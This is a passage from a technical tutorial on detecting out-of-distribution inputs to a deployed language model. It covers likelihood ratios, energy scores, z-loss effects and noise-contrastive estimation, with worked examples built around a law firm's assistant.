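| Ling (email) | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.998 |

On the text messages, the ratio performs clearly worse than likelihood. The researchers attribute this to spammers misspelling words on purpose to get past filters, while the base model represents ordinary language. Suppose a misspelt advertisement of 30 tokens has a loss of 6.0 nats per token under the base model and 6.1 under the tuned model, while a friend's message of the same length has losses of 4.0 and 3.9. The log-likelihoods under the tuned model, −183 and −117, differ by 66 nats, but the ratio scores, +3 and −3, differ by only 6, because the misspellings raise the loss under both models and the subtraction cancels the increase. The ratio also performs slightly worse than likelihood on SpamAssassin, whose messages contain a lot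 of email header data, which is not ordinary language either.

This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by correcting the spelling and running the comparison again. Message length might also explain the result, since advertisements often fill a text message, personal messages often don't, and longer messages get lower likelihoods.

The ratio detected spam almost perfectly after the researchers also tuned the base model on spam. But tuning on spam turns the task into ordinary classification with labelled examples, and a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, had already scored 0.997 at that task on the text messages. The tuned base model also represents the spam in the collection, and future spam may look different.

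Misspellings matter to an operator even outside spam, because they can make the model less accurate. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that putting a typo in 5% of the words of exam-style questions cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%. A detector that cancels out the effect of misspellings on its score would pass inputs on which the model is noticeably less reliable.

### Scoring the question or the answer

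Questions are often too short to give much evidence of whether they are OOD. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the tuned model answer first, then compared the ratios for the question, the answer, the two together, and the answer given the question. They used three ready-made Llama 2 models, tuned for mathematics, law and medicine. The OOD questions below come from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and PIQA, which concerns everyday physical tasks.

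| Tuned model | OOD questions | Question | Answer | Both together | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| MetaMath-7B | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| law-chat-7B | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| law-chat-7B | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| medicine-chat-7B | BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |
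| medicine-chat-7B | PIQA | 1.000 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0.247 |

The ratio for the answer given the question is the best of the four for the mathematics model, but for the legal model it gets the ranking backward, scoring almost every PIQA question as more familiar than the legal ones. The operator would need OOD examples to discover this. The ratio for the answer alone is the safest of the four. Its lowest AUROC in all the experiments was 0.496, about the same as chance, for a 13-billion-parameter mathematics model.

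A short calculation suggests why the answer given the question is so erratic. The tuned model itself produced the answer. Averaged over all the answers it might sample, the score is therefore

average of log (p_base(a | q) / p_tuned(a | q)) = −KL(p_tuned(· | q) ‖ p_base(· | q))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. So the score reflects how far tuning has changed the model's answers to this question. The detector works if tuning changed the answers to familiar questions most. It fails if tuning also taught the model a general manner, such as long and chatty explanations, that shows up more strongly in answers to household questions than in answers to legal ones. Zhang and colleagues don't examine the cause, and the legal model's answers would have to be inspected to confirm this one.

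### How the model was tuned

The ratio relies on the tuned model being an estimate of p_in, and common ways of tuning an assistant do not produce one.

Many developers mask the prompt during tuning and compute the loss only on the answer. The training objective contains log p(a | q) but no term for p(q). Tuning may still shift the probabilities of questions, since the same weights predict both, but it doesn't train the model to make familiar questions more probable. There is therefore little reason to expect a ratio computed on the question alone to work. The law firm could avoid this problem by training a second LoRA adapter on its clients' questions, with the loss on every token, and using that adapter only for detection.

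Preference training causes a different problem. Here developers adjust the model to earn a high reward r(q, a) for its answers, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches the optimum of that trade-off, the result is

p_tuned(a | q) = p_start(a | q) · exp(r(q, a) / β) / Z(q)

and the log ratio of starting model to tuned model becomes log Z(q) − r(q, a)/β. With β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is one unit higher scores 10 nats lower, however familiar or unfamiliar the question is. The ratio now mostly measures how much the reward favours the answer. For a detector, the operator should compare the base model with a version tuned on familiar text by ordinary likelihood training, before any preference training.

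Some operators can't compute the ratio for their deployed model. It requires the probability of every input token under both models, and a commercial interface may return only text, or only the probabilities of generated tokens. *At the Edge of Understanding* tested OpenAI's models on misspelt questions through the company's interface, without access to their weights or internal processes. An operator with similarly limited access can run a small open model and its tuned version next to the commercial one. The ratio between those two can still distinguish familiar traffic from other traffic, because the operator chose the reference, but it carries no information about what the commercial model learned.

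### Energy from a classifier's outputs

Now suppose the law firm has a classifier that sorts messages into injury, family and property cases. For each message it computes three unrestricted numbers, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the total itself:

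E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) / T)

where fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i and T is a temperature. They found T = 1 sufficient, and larger values made detection worse. The energy is then simply the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. Two messages can have the same probabilities and very different energies.

| | Injury | Family | Property | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
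| Message A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| Message B | 5 | −3 | −4 | 0.9995 | −5.0 |

The older practice of flagging inputs whose highest softmax probability is low can't separate these two messages, but their energies mark B as less familiar. Liu and colleagues show a real case from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle images. The classifier gave a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

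When the detector was set to accept 95% of familiar images, using the energy instead of the softmax probability reduced the share of OOD images it accepted from 51.0% to 33.0% across six OOD sets. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets, including the house numbers. With CIFAR-100 as the reference, the detector still accepted 73.6% of OOD images using the energy, compared with 80.4% using the softmax probability.

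Sources disagree on the sign of the energy score, so it is worth checking in any implementation. Liu and colleagues threshold −E, which gives familiar inputs the higher score. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses E, where higher values mean an input is more likely OOD, and that is also the convention here. Valdenegro-Toro gives the same formula but states that OOD inputs usually have lower energy than familiar ones, which contradicts the example above and probably refers to −E. The base-to-tuned ratio can also be reversed. Zhang and colleagues define it with the base model in the numerator but describe it in one sentence as the inverse. Scoring a few dozen texts of known origin will reveal a reversed sign.

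### Ordinary training does not fix the energy

Liu and colleagues describe the energy as provably aligned with the density of the inputs. That claim is too strong. The usual training loss for an example with true class y is

loss = −f_y(x) + log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

Adding the same number c to every logit changes the first term by −c and the second by +c, so the loss stays the same. The logits for messages A and B differ only by such a shift, with c = 5. The shift can also vary from input to input, so for any classifier there is another that makes the same predictions and has the same loss on every example, but gives the inputs energies in any order we like. The training data give no basis for choosing between the two.

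Yet the energy does work to some extent, so something about training must favour useful values. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, points out that the gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so they don't push all the logits up or down together. Suppose a three-class example starts with logits (0, 0, 0), which gives an energy of −1.1. Gradient steps that act directly on the logits keep their sum at zero while widening the gap between the correct class and the others, and might end at (6, −3, −3), with an energy of −6.0. Training therefore tends to lower the energy of training examples. An input with few of the features the network learned to recognise would get a smaller gap and a higher energy.

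Real training changes weights instead of individual logits, so this account is only approximate and results differ between networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares three image classifiers and finds that the softmax probability did best on one, the energy on another and the largest logit on the third. *TriScore* (2026) describes another source of error in classifiers, which is that some classes get larger logits than others across all familiar data, even when the evidence in a particular input is no stronger. To correct for this, it subtracts the average logits, measured on familiar data, before computing the energy.

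Liu and colleagues also offer a way to fix the scale, provided the operator has a set of auxiliary outliers. They continue training the classifier with an extra penalty:

(max(0, E(x_in) − m_in))² + (max(0, m_out − E(x_out)))²

For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. (The main text swaps the candidate values for the two margins, but the appendix lists them correctly.) A familiar image with an energy of −20 gets a penalty of (−20 + 23)² = 9, and an outlier with an energy of −7 gets a penalty of (−5 + 7)² = 4. Familiar images at or below −23 and outliers at or above −5 get no penalty. Because the penalty depends on E itself, adding the same constant to all the logits can now change the loss.

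The researchers took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. The share of OOD images accepted fell from 33.0% to 3.3% for CIFAR-10, and from 73.6% to 47.6% for CIFAR-100, with little change in classification accuracy. The improvement is large, but the energy is now a meaningful signal of OOD inputs only for images that are the same as, or very similar to, the auxiliary outliers used in training.

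### What the z-loss does to the signal

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. At every position t it computes a logit for each possible next token, and the energy is −log Z_t, where Z_t is the softmax denominator at that position. An operator could average this over a message. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) uses a related quantity, the negative logit of the token that actually occurred, to rank scientific hypotheses. The paper notes that two hypotheses with identical softmax probabilities can get different energies. The two kinds of score differ by the log normaliser:

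−z_t[x_t] = −log p(x_t | earlier tokens) − log Z_t

Some developers control log Z_t during pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes adding 10⁻⁴ · (log Z)² to the loss of the open language model OLMo 2 to keep the values in the final softmax from growing too large. This term, called the z-loss, is smallest when Z = 1, where the energy is zero.

The z-loss can control the common shift over a long training run despite its small coefficient, because the ordinary loss, as Kim's analysis shows, has no gradient in that direction. At log Z = 10, the penalty is only 0.01 and its gradient along the common shift is 0.002. The z-loss should therefore bring the energy as close to zero as the network can manage on every kind of text in the pretraining data. For a language model, that includes almost everything the law firm would call OOD. Medical questions, Swahili and broken markup would all have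 energies near zero, as would the legal questions.

The z-loss can bring Z to 1 without changing the model's predictions. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out that minimising the z-loss does not force the logits to zero. When Z = 1, each logit equals the log probability of its token. Message A's logits would become roughly (−0.0005, −8.0, −9.0), which favour the first class just as strongly. So the z-loss can remove the information that the energy adds to the probabilities, but the base-to-tuned ratio keeps all its information because it uses only probabilities.

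Centring the output layer, another stabilising technique, has a comparable effect. It subtracts the average logit at each position, which would turn A and B into the same three numbers. The energy still varies between inputs, but it depends only on the softmax probabilities, so two messages with the same probabilities get the same energy.

How much signal remains has to be measured for each model. Kim's experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models examine training stability and prediction quality. Text unlike anything in pretraining could have a log Z far above or below zero, in which case the distance from zero would be a better score than the energy. Later tuning without the z-loss could also let the energies drift apart again. An operator can check by recording log Z on a few hundred familiar messages and a few hundred unfamiliar ones. If both sets lie within a few hundredths of zero, the energy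 isn't useful for that model.

### Tests on language models

There are fewer direct tests of the energy on OOD text than on images, and the text results are not encouraging. Li and colleagues used a version of BART, an older language model, already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Its familiar data covered many genres, and the OOD data came from image captions or questions about Wikipedia. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, the energy accepted 95.0% of the caption pairs, the same as flagging at random. It accepted 88.3% of the Wikipedia pairs, slightly worse than the softmax probability's 82.6%.

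*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) offers a broader comparison on larger models, though these are now several generations old. It tested the commonly used detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, both as released and after tuning on familiar data. The best detector simply measured the cosine distance between a text's internal representation and those of familiar texts. The researchers' explanation is that large models spread their representations over all directions, whereas smaller models such as BERT crowd them into a few. According to the summary of the study in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, tuning on familiar data could improve detection. Such tuning also makes the base-to-tuned ratio possible.

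Newer work tends to change the detector or the task. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that many detectors assume a classifier, while a language model usually has no separate classification layer. It proposes a method, tested on summarisation and translation, that learns how to weight the tokens of a text, because a plain average can make a familiar and an unfamiliar text look the same. An average of per-token energies probably has the same weakness, since one strange clause in a long letter would barely change it.

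Two other groups apply these scores to hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) sample several answers, group them by meaning and compute energies from the logits. They argue that the softmax discards information about the model's uncertainty. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat next-token prediction as classification and adapt OOD scores to it. Their method detects hallucinations in reasoning tasks with good accuracy from a single answer. Both results suggest that a language model's outputs can help detect its errors. But a model can hallucinate on a familiar question, so neither result establishes that the energy detects OOD inputs.

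The energy formula works well when a network is trained to use it. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector for answers in which a model followed a user's instruction against the operator's. The detector feeds the model's internal representation of the finished answer to a small network with two outputs and computes the energy from those outputs. Training required each violating answer to have an energy at least one unit above that of a compliant answer. On Mistral-7B, the detector raised false alarms on 2.7% of compliant answers when it caught 95% of violations. That rate was 16.6% for types of instruction absent from training, even though the detector had been trained with labels for both kinds of answer.

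*At the Edge of Understanding* computes its "energy score" from a sparse autoencoder rather than from logits. The autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs the model's internal activations from a small number of features. The score is the sum of the reconstruction error and a measure of how rarely the active features occur.

### Whether classifier scores answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that no refinement will make such scores reliable, because a classifier's outputs reflect its confidence about which familiar class an input belongs to, not whether the input came from another distribution. A classifier can be confident about an input from another distribution and uncertain about one from the distribution it was trained on.

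Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and classifiers give uncertain predictions for them even though they are plainly in-distribution. The scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers can also be confidently wrong about OOD inputs. The researchers trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks. Across 14 image models and three OOD collections, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images with the softmax probability and over 60% with the energy.

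Their criticism also applies to distances between internal representations. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks need not learn features that separate dogs from cats, and a standard distance measure distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. Models learn more features as they get larger, but slowly. Even when an image model was trained on internet-scale data, a classifier trained on both familiar and OOD examples could not fully separate their representations. Adding familiar data doesn't help methods that measure uncertainty about a model's parameters either, because that uncertainty shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, while the number of OOD inputs doesn't fall.

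The energy isn't simply a measure of confidence in a label, since messages A and B have identical label probabilities but different energies. This is a weak defence of the score, however, because ordinary training leaves that difference undetermined. A better argument is that operators often care less about where an input came from than about whether the model will handle it badly, and doubt about the label is relevant to that. Li and colleagues concede that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. A score that measures doubt about the label instead of the input's origin can still be useful if somebody has tested it on the traffic in question. In the law firm's case, though, the classifier might confidently sort a question about a rash under "injury", and no test on familiar messages would reveal the mistake.

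The base-to-tuned ratio has a better justification, because it tries to estimate p(x | OOD)/p(x), the quantity that Li and colleagues say a detector should estimate. In their one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD values follow one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact ratio achieves an AUROC of 0.921, while the exact density of the familiar values achieves about 0.855 because it also flags values far below zero, which are hardly ever OOD. The accuracy of the base-to-tuned estimate depends on how well the base model represents the OOD inputs that arrive, and it represented misspelt text messages badly.

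## Training a classifier against noise

The base-to-tuned ratio requires two language models that both output the probability of every token in an input. An operator can also learn a density ratio from samples alone, by training a classifier to tell familiar texts from other texts, called noise. The noise can be anything from random strings to Wikipedia articles. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) turned this kind of classification into a method for fitting energy-based models, known as NCE.

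### From a classifier to a density ratio

Suppose the operator draws equal numbers of familiar texts from p_in and noise texts from p_noise. A network maps each text x to a logit h(x). The network's probability that the text is familiar is σ = 1/(1 + exp(−h(x))). The logistic loss is −log σ for a familiar text and −log(1 − σ) for a noise text.

Now consider one particular text. It turns up among the familiar samples in proportion to p_in(x) and among the noise samples in proportion to p_noise(x), so its contribution to the average loss is proportional to

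−p_in(x) · log σ − p_noise(x) · log(1 − σ)

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives the best possible output:

σ* = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_noise(x))

If eight out of ten copies of a text came from the familiar set, the best answer is 0.8. The logit is the logarithm of the odds σ/(1 − σ), so

h*(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_noise(x)

The OOD score is −h(x), the log density ratio with the noise distribution as the outlier proxy. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, point out that training needs samples from both distributions but doesn't need to know either density. The noise can therefore be a collection of documents whose distribution has no known formula.

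If the operator can compute p_noise(x), the classifier also yields an energy. The operator builds the logit as

h(x) = −E(x) + c − log p_noise(x)

and trains the single number c together with E. At the optimum, c equals −log Z. The table applies this to the law firm's four possible inputs from the first section, with noise that produces each of them equally often.

| Input | p_in | p_noise | Best logit | Best logit + log p_noise |
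|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal question | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.16 | −0.22 |
| Medical question | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.92 | −2.30 |
| Swahili message | 0.06 | 0.25 | −1.43 | −2.81 |
| Broken markup | 0.04 | 0.25 | −1.83 | −3.22 |

The last column is log p_in. If we fix the energy of the legal question at zero, as before, c is −0.22 and Z is exp(0.22) = 1.25, the same value we got earlier by adding up all the inputs. We have to fix some value because adding the same constant to E and c leaves the logit unchanged. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) describes the common alternative for flexible networks, which is to set Z to 1 and let E absorb the constant.

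Maximum likelihood can't learn c this way. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) explain in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* that raising c makes the data look more probable without limit. In NCE, raising c also raises the logits of the noise samples, which the loss penalises. Gutmann illustrates this in *NCE and its Generalizations* with a bell curve of unknown height and width. The correct log height for a standard Gaussian is −0.92, and the optimiser can search for it among curves that don't integrate to one.

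Older methods of handling Z are computationally intensive or unreliable. Song and Kingma describe maximum-likelihood training in which every update needs fresh samples from the model, usually drawn by a long random walk. Another option is to estimate Z by averaging exp(−E(x))/p₀(x) over samples from a simpler distribution p₀. Carbone (2024), in *Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models*, warns that this estimate is likely to be very poor unless p₀ is tailored to the model. NCE also depends on a good match, but a poor match causes different problems.

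### The procedure

1. Collect n familiar texts from the reference, and set some more aside for choosing the threshold.
2. Draw m noise texts and let ν = m/n.
3. Train a network h(x) to minimise the average of log(1 + ν · exp(−h(x))) over the familiar texts plus ν times the average of log(1 + exp(h(x))/ν) over the noise texts.
4. Give each new input the OOD score −h(x).
5. To get an energy as well, use noise with a computable density and write h(x) in step 3 as −E(x) + c − log p_noise(x).

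The factor ν corrects for unequal sample sizes. With ten noise texts per familiar one, an ordinary classifier's logits would all be too low by log 10, or about 2.3. This offset wouldn't change the ranking of inputs, but it would give the wrong Z.

For step 2, Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that has a formula for its log density, is easy to sample, and resembles the data in some respect, such as its covariance. They also recommend drawing as many noise samples as the available computing power allows. They show that when the noise has the same distribution as the data and there are ν noise samples per data sample, the squared error of a normalised model is 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood. The squared error is therefore twice as large with equal sample sizes and 1.1 times as large with ten noise samples per data sample.

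### Noise must cover the data

Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that, with unlimited samples and a flexible enough classifier, the true log density is the only optimum, provided that p_noise is positive wherever p_in is. In their example of a violation, the data lie only on the positive half of the number line and the noise only on the negative half, so the classifier can separate the two perfectly without learning how the data are distributed.

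Suppose the law firm's noise is entirely in English. Every Swahili text in the training set then belongs to the familiar class, and the network can keep lowering its loss by raising the logits of Swahili texts. It never learns whether Swahili makes up 6% of the traffic or 0.06%, and it may score a Swahili advertisement as extremely familiar. Text that occurs only in the noise causes no such problem, because its logit should be very low. Where neither the familiar set nor the noise has samples, the loss doesn't constrain the logit at all, which is a separate problem that appears after release.

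Noise can easily meet the formal condition of covering the data without covering it in practice. For continuous data, any Gaussian meets the condition because its density is positive everywhere. For text, strings of random tokens meet it because every string has some chance of appearing. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a given question of twenty tokens appears about once in 10^94 samples, so the classifier will never be trained on noise that looks anything like a question.

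### When the task is too easy

A classifier can separate data from noise almost perfectly and still estimate the density ratio badly. If the correct logit for a familiar text is 400 and the network outputs 20, the loss on that text is only two billionths, so correcting the error would barely reduce the loss. In 2020, Rhodes and colleagues called a gap this large between data and noise a "density chasm".

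Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, worked out the consequences for about the simplest case there is. Data and noise are one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 whose means lie a distance R apart, and the model has to learn the mean of the data and the normalising constant. Training starts with the model equal to the noise, where the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The lowest achievable loss is between half and twice

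exp(−R²/8)

This expression is 0.14 at R = 4 and about 0.000004 at R = 10. The curvature of the loss near the optimum shrinks by the same exponential factor, so a model with a noticeably wrong mean has almost the same loss as the correct one.

Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with the usual step sizes then needs exponentially many steps to get near the right answer, and so does Newton's method, which takes the curvature into account. The proof uses exact averages instead of samples, so collecting more data doesn't help. Dividing each gradient by its own length does help, because it keeps the steps from shrinking where the loss is flat. For the two Gaussians, the number of steps then grows only as R⁶. They also propose replacing the logistic loss with an exponential one, which guarantees a polynomial number of steps for a broader family of distributions. On Gaussians in one and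 sixteen dimensions, and on images of handwritten digits, normalised steps beat ordinary gradient descent. However, the exponential loss can be numerically unstable when data and noise are far apart.

Better optimisation solves only part of the problem. Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, show that the estimate itself can be bad even if the optimiser finds the exact minimum. Their argument starts from the curvature of the loss at the correct answer:

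½ ∫ [p_in(x) · p_noise(x) / (p_in(x) + p_noise(x))] · T(x)T(x)ᵀ dx

where T(x) lists the features whose weights the model learns. The fraction in brackets is never larger than the smaller of the two densities, so only inputs that both distributions produce can add much to the curvature. A nearly flat loss means that random variation in the samples can move the minimum a long way.

They then follow a common recipe and choose Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the data. The data have independent coordinates, each with a density proportional to exp(−x⁴/σ⁴), a single hump with a flatter top than a Gaussian. In one dimension the two distributions are hard to tell apart. Their overlap, the integral of √(p_in · p_noise), is about 0.99. But the overlaps of independent coordinates multiply, so in 1,000 dimensions the total is about 0.00007. Lee and colleagues prove that the mean squared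 error of the estimate is at least

exp(Ω(d)) / n

where Ω(d) stands for something that grows at least in proportion to the dimension d. Each added dimension therefore multiplies the number of samples needed for a given accuracy.

In simulations with 500 data samples and 70 to 120 dimensions, the error grew almost exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the theory predicts. The data was artificial and chosen to make the proof work, so real data could behave better. Still, the noise failed even though it met the first three of Gutmann and Hyvärinen's recommendations, including having the same covariance as the data.

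Text can produce much wider gaps than these. Suppose a typical familiar text is like the lease question in the previous section, with 50 tokens and a loss of 2.4 nats per token under the tuned model. If the noise is random tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the text's loss under the noise distribution is 10.8 nats per token, so the correct logit is about 50 × (10.8 − 2.4) = 420. If the noise comes from the base model, the loss is 3.2 nats per token and the correct logit is about 40. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* describes trouble when the average log ratio exceeds tens of nats, so even the base model may be too far from the familiar text for a classifier trained from scratch. One remedy is to split the gap into smaller steps.

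Yu and colleagues propose a cheaper one, which is to multiply the weight of the noise term in the loss by a factor M without drawing more noise. The gradient then becomes

∫ [M / (M + r(x))] · (p_in(x) − p_model(x)) · ∇f(x) dx

where r(x) is the model's current ratio of data to noise density and ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. At an input where r is a million, ordinary NCE (M = 1) multiplies the model's error by a millionth, while M = 1,000 multiplies it by about a thousandth. As M grows, the factor approaches 1 and the gradient approaches that of maximum likelihood. The price is variance, because a few noise samples now carry a great deal of weight. The analysis puts the best M at no more than one to ten times √n, which for 10,000 samples is at most 100 to 1,000. Yu and colleagues report strong results on image generation and anomaly detection. For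 text with log ratios in the hundreds of nats, though, no M in that range would make much difference.

### The best noise is not the data

If distant noise makes the task too easy, the obvious solution is noise that a classifier can't distinguish from the data. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, show that this isn't optimal either. They looked for the noise that minimises the error in a single parameter of a Gaussian. When the parameter was the variance and the noise had to be Gaussian too, the best noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data. Without that restriction, and with nearly all the samples being noise, the best distribution is

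p_noise(x) ∝ p_in(x) · |x² − v|

for a data variance v. It avoids x = ±√v because a small change in the variance leaves the density there unchanged, so samples at those points say nothing about the variance. In general, the best noise concentrates on inputs where the data are common and the density is sensitive to the parameter.

Chehab and colleagues also found that noise should usually make up less than half of the samples. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), a follow-up, gives an even split as best when noise and data have the same distribution. These recommendations are for a fixed total number of samples, assuming that data are plentiful and computing time is scarce. The advice to draw as much noise as possible suits the opposite case, such as a law firm that has only a few hundred approved conversations but can generate as much noise as it likes.

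These results are for toy problems with one parameter, and calculating the ideal noise requires already knowing the data distribution. They also concern the accuracy of an estimated density, whereas an operator may want to use the classifier directly as a detector. If the noise had exactly the distribution of the data, the correct logit would be zero for every input. Adding log p_noise to the logit would still recover the density, but the logit alone would be useless as an OOD score. For direct use, the noise should resemble the OOD inputs that the operator expects, while overlapping with the data enough that the classifier can't easily separate the two.

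### Noise for text

A classifier learns whatever differences separate its two training sets, starting with the easiest ones. The table gives the likely results for the law firm.

| Noise | What the classifier can use | What it has little reason to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of random tokens | Whether the text is language at all | Topic, tone, which language |
| Familiar texts with some tokens replaced | Words that don't fit their context | Topic, length, format |
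| Samples from the base model | Topic, and traces of machine writing | Whatever the base model shares with clients |
| Samples from the tuned model | Mistakes that the tuned model makes | Topic and format |
| An unrelated collection of documents | Topic, format, length and house style | Anything that both collections have in common |

Random strings are the weakest choice of noise, because a classifier trained against them will accept nearly any real sentence, including the question about a rash. Replacing one word in seven of a client's letter makes the task harder, because the classifier has to detect errors such as "the landlord must banana the deposit". A classifier trained this way might catch broken markup or scrambled messages. It would probably still accept the rash question, since the question is fluent and no training example penalises its topic.

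Language models are attractive as a source of noise because they are easy to sample and their densities are computable. In 2020, Deng and colleagues used this for what they called residual energy-based models. They defined

p(x) = p_LM(x) · exp(−E(x)) / Z

where p_LM is an ordinary language model, and trained E to tell human text from the language model's samples. With p_LM as the noise distribution, log p_noise cancels and the classifier's logit is simply −E(x) − log Z. The network therefore learns only a correction to a model that is already good, which is a much smaller gap to cross.

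A detector needs the full quantity, E(x) − log p_LM(x), because the correction E(x) alone can miss messages that are off topic. Suppose the noise comes from the law firm's tuned model. Both training sets then consist of legal messages, so E measures how human a message looks. A stranger's question about a rash was written by a human, so E may be low, and only the language model term accounts for topic. Samples from the base model cover more topics, but the classifier can still separate the two sets by recognising machine writing, which would make every message typed by a person look familiar.

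Noise for NCE should be sampled from the model's full distribution. Many systems sample only from the forty or so most probable tokens at each step, which gives every other token a probability of zero. A long letter from a client will almost certainly contain some token outside that list, so noise sampled this way fails Gutmann and Hyvärinen's condition.

Clark and colleagues applied the idea to single words in a 2020 model called Electric. A small network replaces some of the tokens in a text, and a larger network learns by NCE to give each token an energy based on the words on both sides. The sum of these energies scores the whole text in one pass, and the researchers used this score to choose among candidate transcripts from a speech recogniser. The noise resembles a bad transcript, which is mostly right with a few wrong words, more than it resembles a message on an unfamiliar topic, which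 has no wrong words.

### Outlier exposure

If the noise is a collection of unrelated documents, the classifier can learn about topic, which is what the law firm mostly cares about. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich popularised this approach in 2019 under the name outlier exposure. They started from a classifier that sorts familiar inputs into classes, and added a penalty that pushes its probabilities towards an even spread on the outliers. A low top probability then marks an input as OOD. They tested the method on both images and text, using Wikipedia passages as the text outliers.

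The derivation used for NCE also shows what this classifier learns. With K classes and a weight λ on the penalty, the best output for class y is

[p_in(x) · p(y | x) + λ · p_out(x) / K] / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)]

where p_out is the distribution of the outliers. The result mixes the density ratio with the uncertainty about the class. Take three classes and λ = 1. A message that is plainly about property, and equally common in both collections, gets a top probability of (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67. A message that never occurs among the outliers, but has a two-thirds chance of being about property and one-third of being about family, also gets 0.67. The first has a density ratio of 1 and the second has a ratio of 0, yet the detector can't tell them apart.

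In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared methods of this type and showed that a plain two-way classifier between familiar and outlier data ranks inputs in the same way as several methods with different formulations, such as one that adds a "background" class. The energy penalty from the previous section implies a similar score, while the score implied by outlier exposure departs from the density ratio, as in the example above. On images, however, all these methods performed about equally well when the researchers trained them in the same way. If that carries over to text, the operator should spend less time choosing the loss and more time choosing the outliers.

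The main risk with outliers is that the network learns to recognize them by style instead of subject. Wikipedia passages are long, impersonal and carefully punctuated, while clients' messages are short and begin with "Hi". A network can separate the two sets perfectly using these differences alone, without learning that clients' messages are about law, and it will then classify the rash question as a client's. Public questions about cooking, health and computers would make better outliers for the law firm, because they resemble its traffic in form but differ in subject. A simple check is to train a second classifier on only length and punctuation. If it does almost as well as the full network, the noise is too easy to distinguish from clients' messages.

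### Classifiers on embeddings

Instead of training a whole language model, an operator can train a small classifier on embeddings from a ready-made encoder. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Ganguly and colleagues, who treat safety as OOD detection, did this in 2026 to compare their method with detectors designed for images, several of which need a classifier's logits or weights. They encoded each text as 1,024 numbers with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and trained a logistic regression to separate familiar texts from synthetic background data.

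This is the simplest form of the two-way classifier from the start of the section, with a logit that is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in the embedding. The logit is exactly right if both sets of embeddings are Gaussian with the same covariance, because the squared terms in the two log densities then cancel. Otherwise it is limited, because a weighted sum rises steadily in one direction and so can't be high in the middle of the familiar texts and low all around them. If the background data lie to one side, a strange text far out on the other side gets a higher logit than a typical familiar text. A small neural network can avoid this, but only if it is trained with noise on every side of the familiar texts. A Gaussian fitted to the familiar embeddings could generate such noise, although Lee and colleagues' result is a reason for caution in 1,024 dimensions.

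### Perturbing the data themselves

Ceylan and Gutmann proposed another source of noise in *Conditional noise-contrastive estimation of unnormalised models* (2018). Instead of choosing one noise distribution for everything, they make noise from each data point x by changing it slightly into y. The classifier sees the pair and has to say which of the two is the original. If a change from x to y is as likely as a change from y to x, the odds that x is the original are p(x)/p(y), and the logit is

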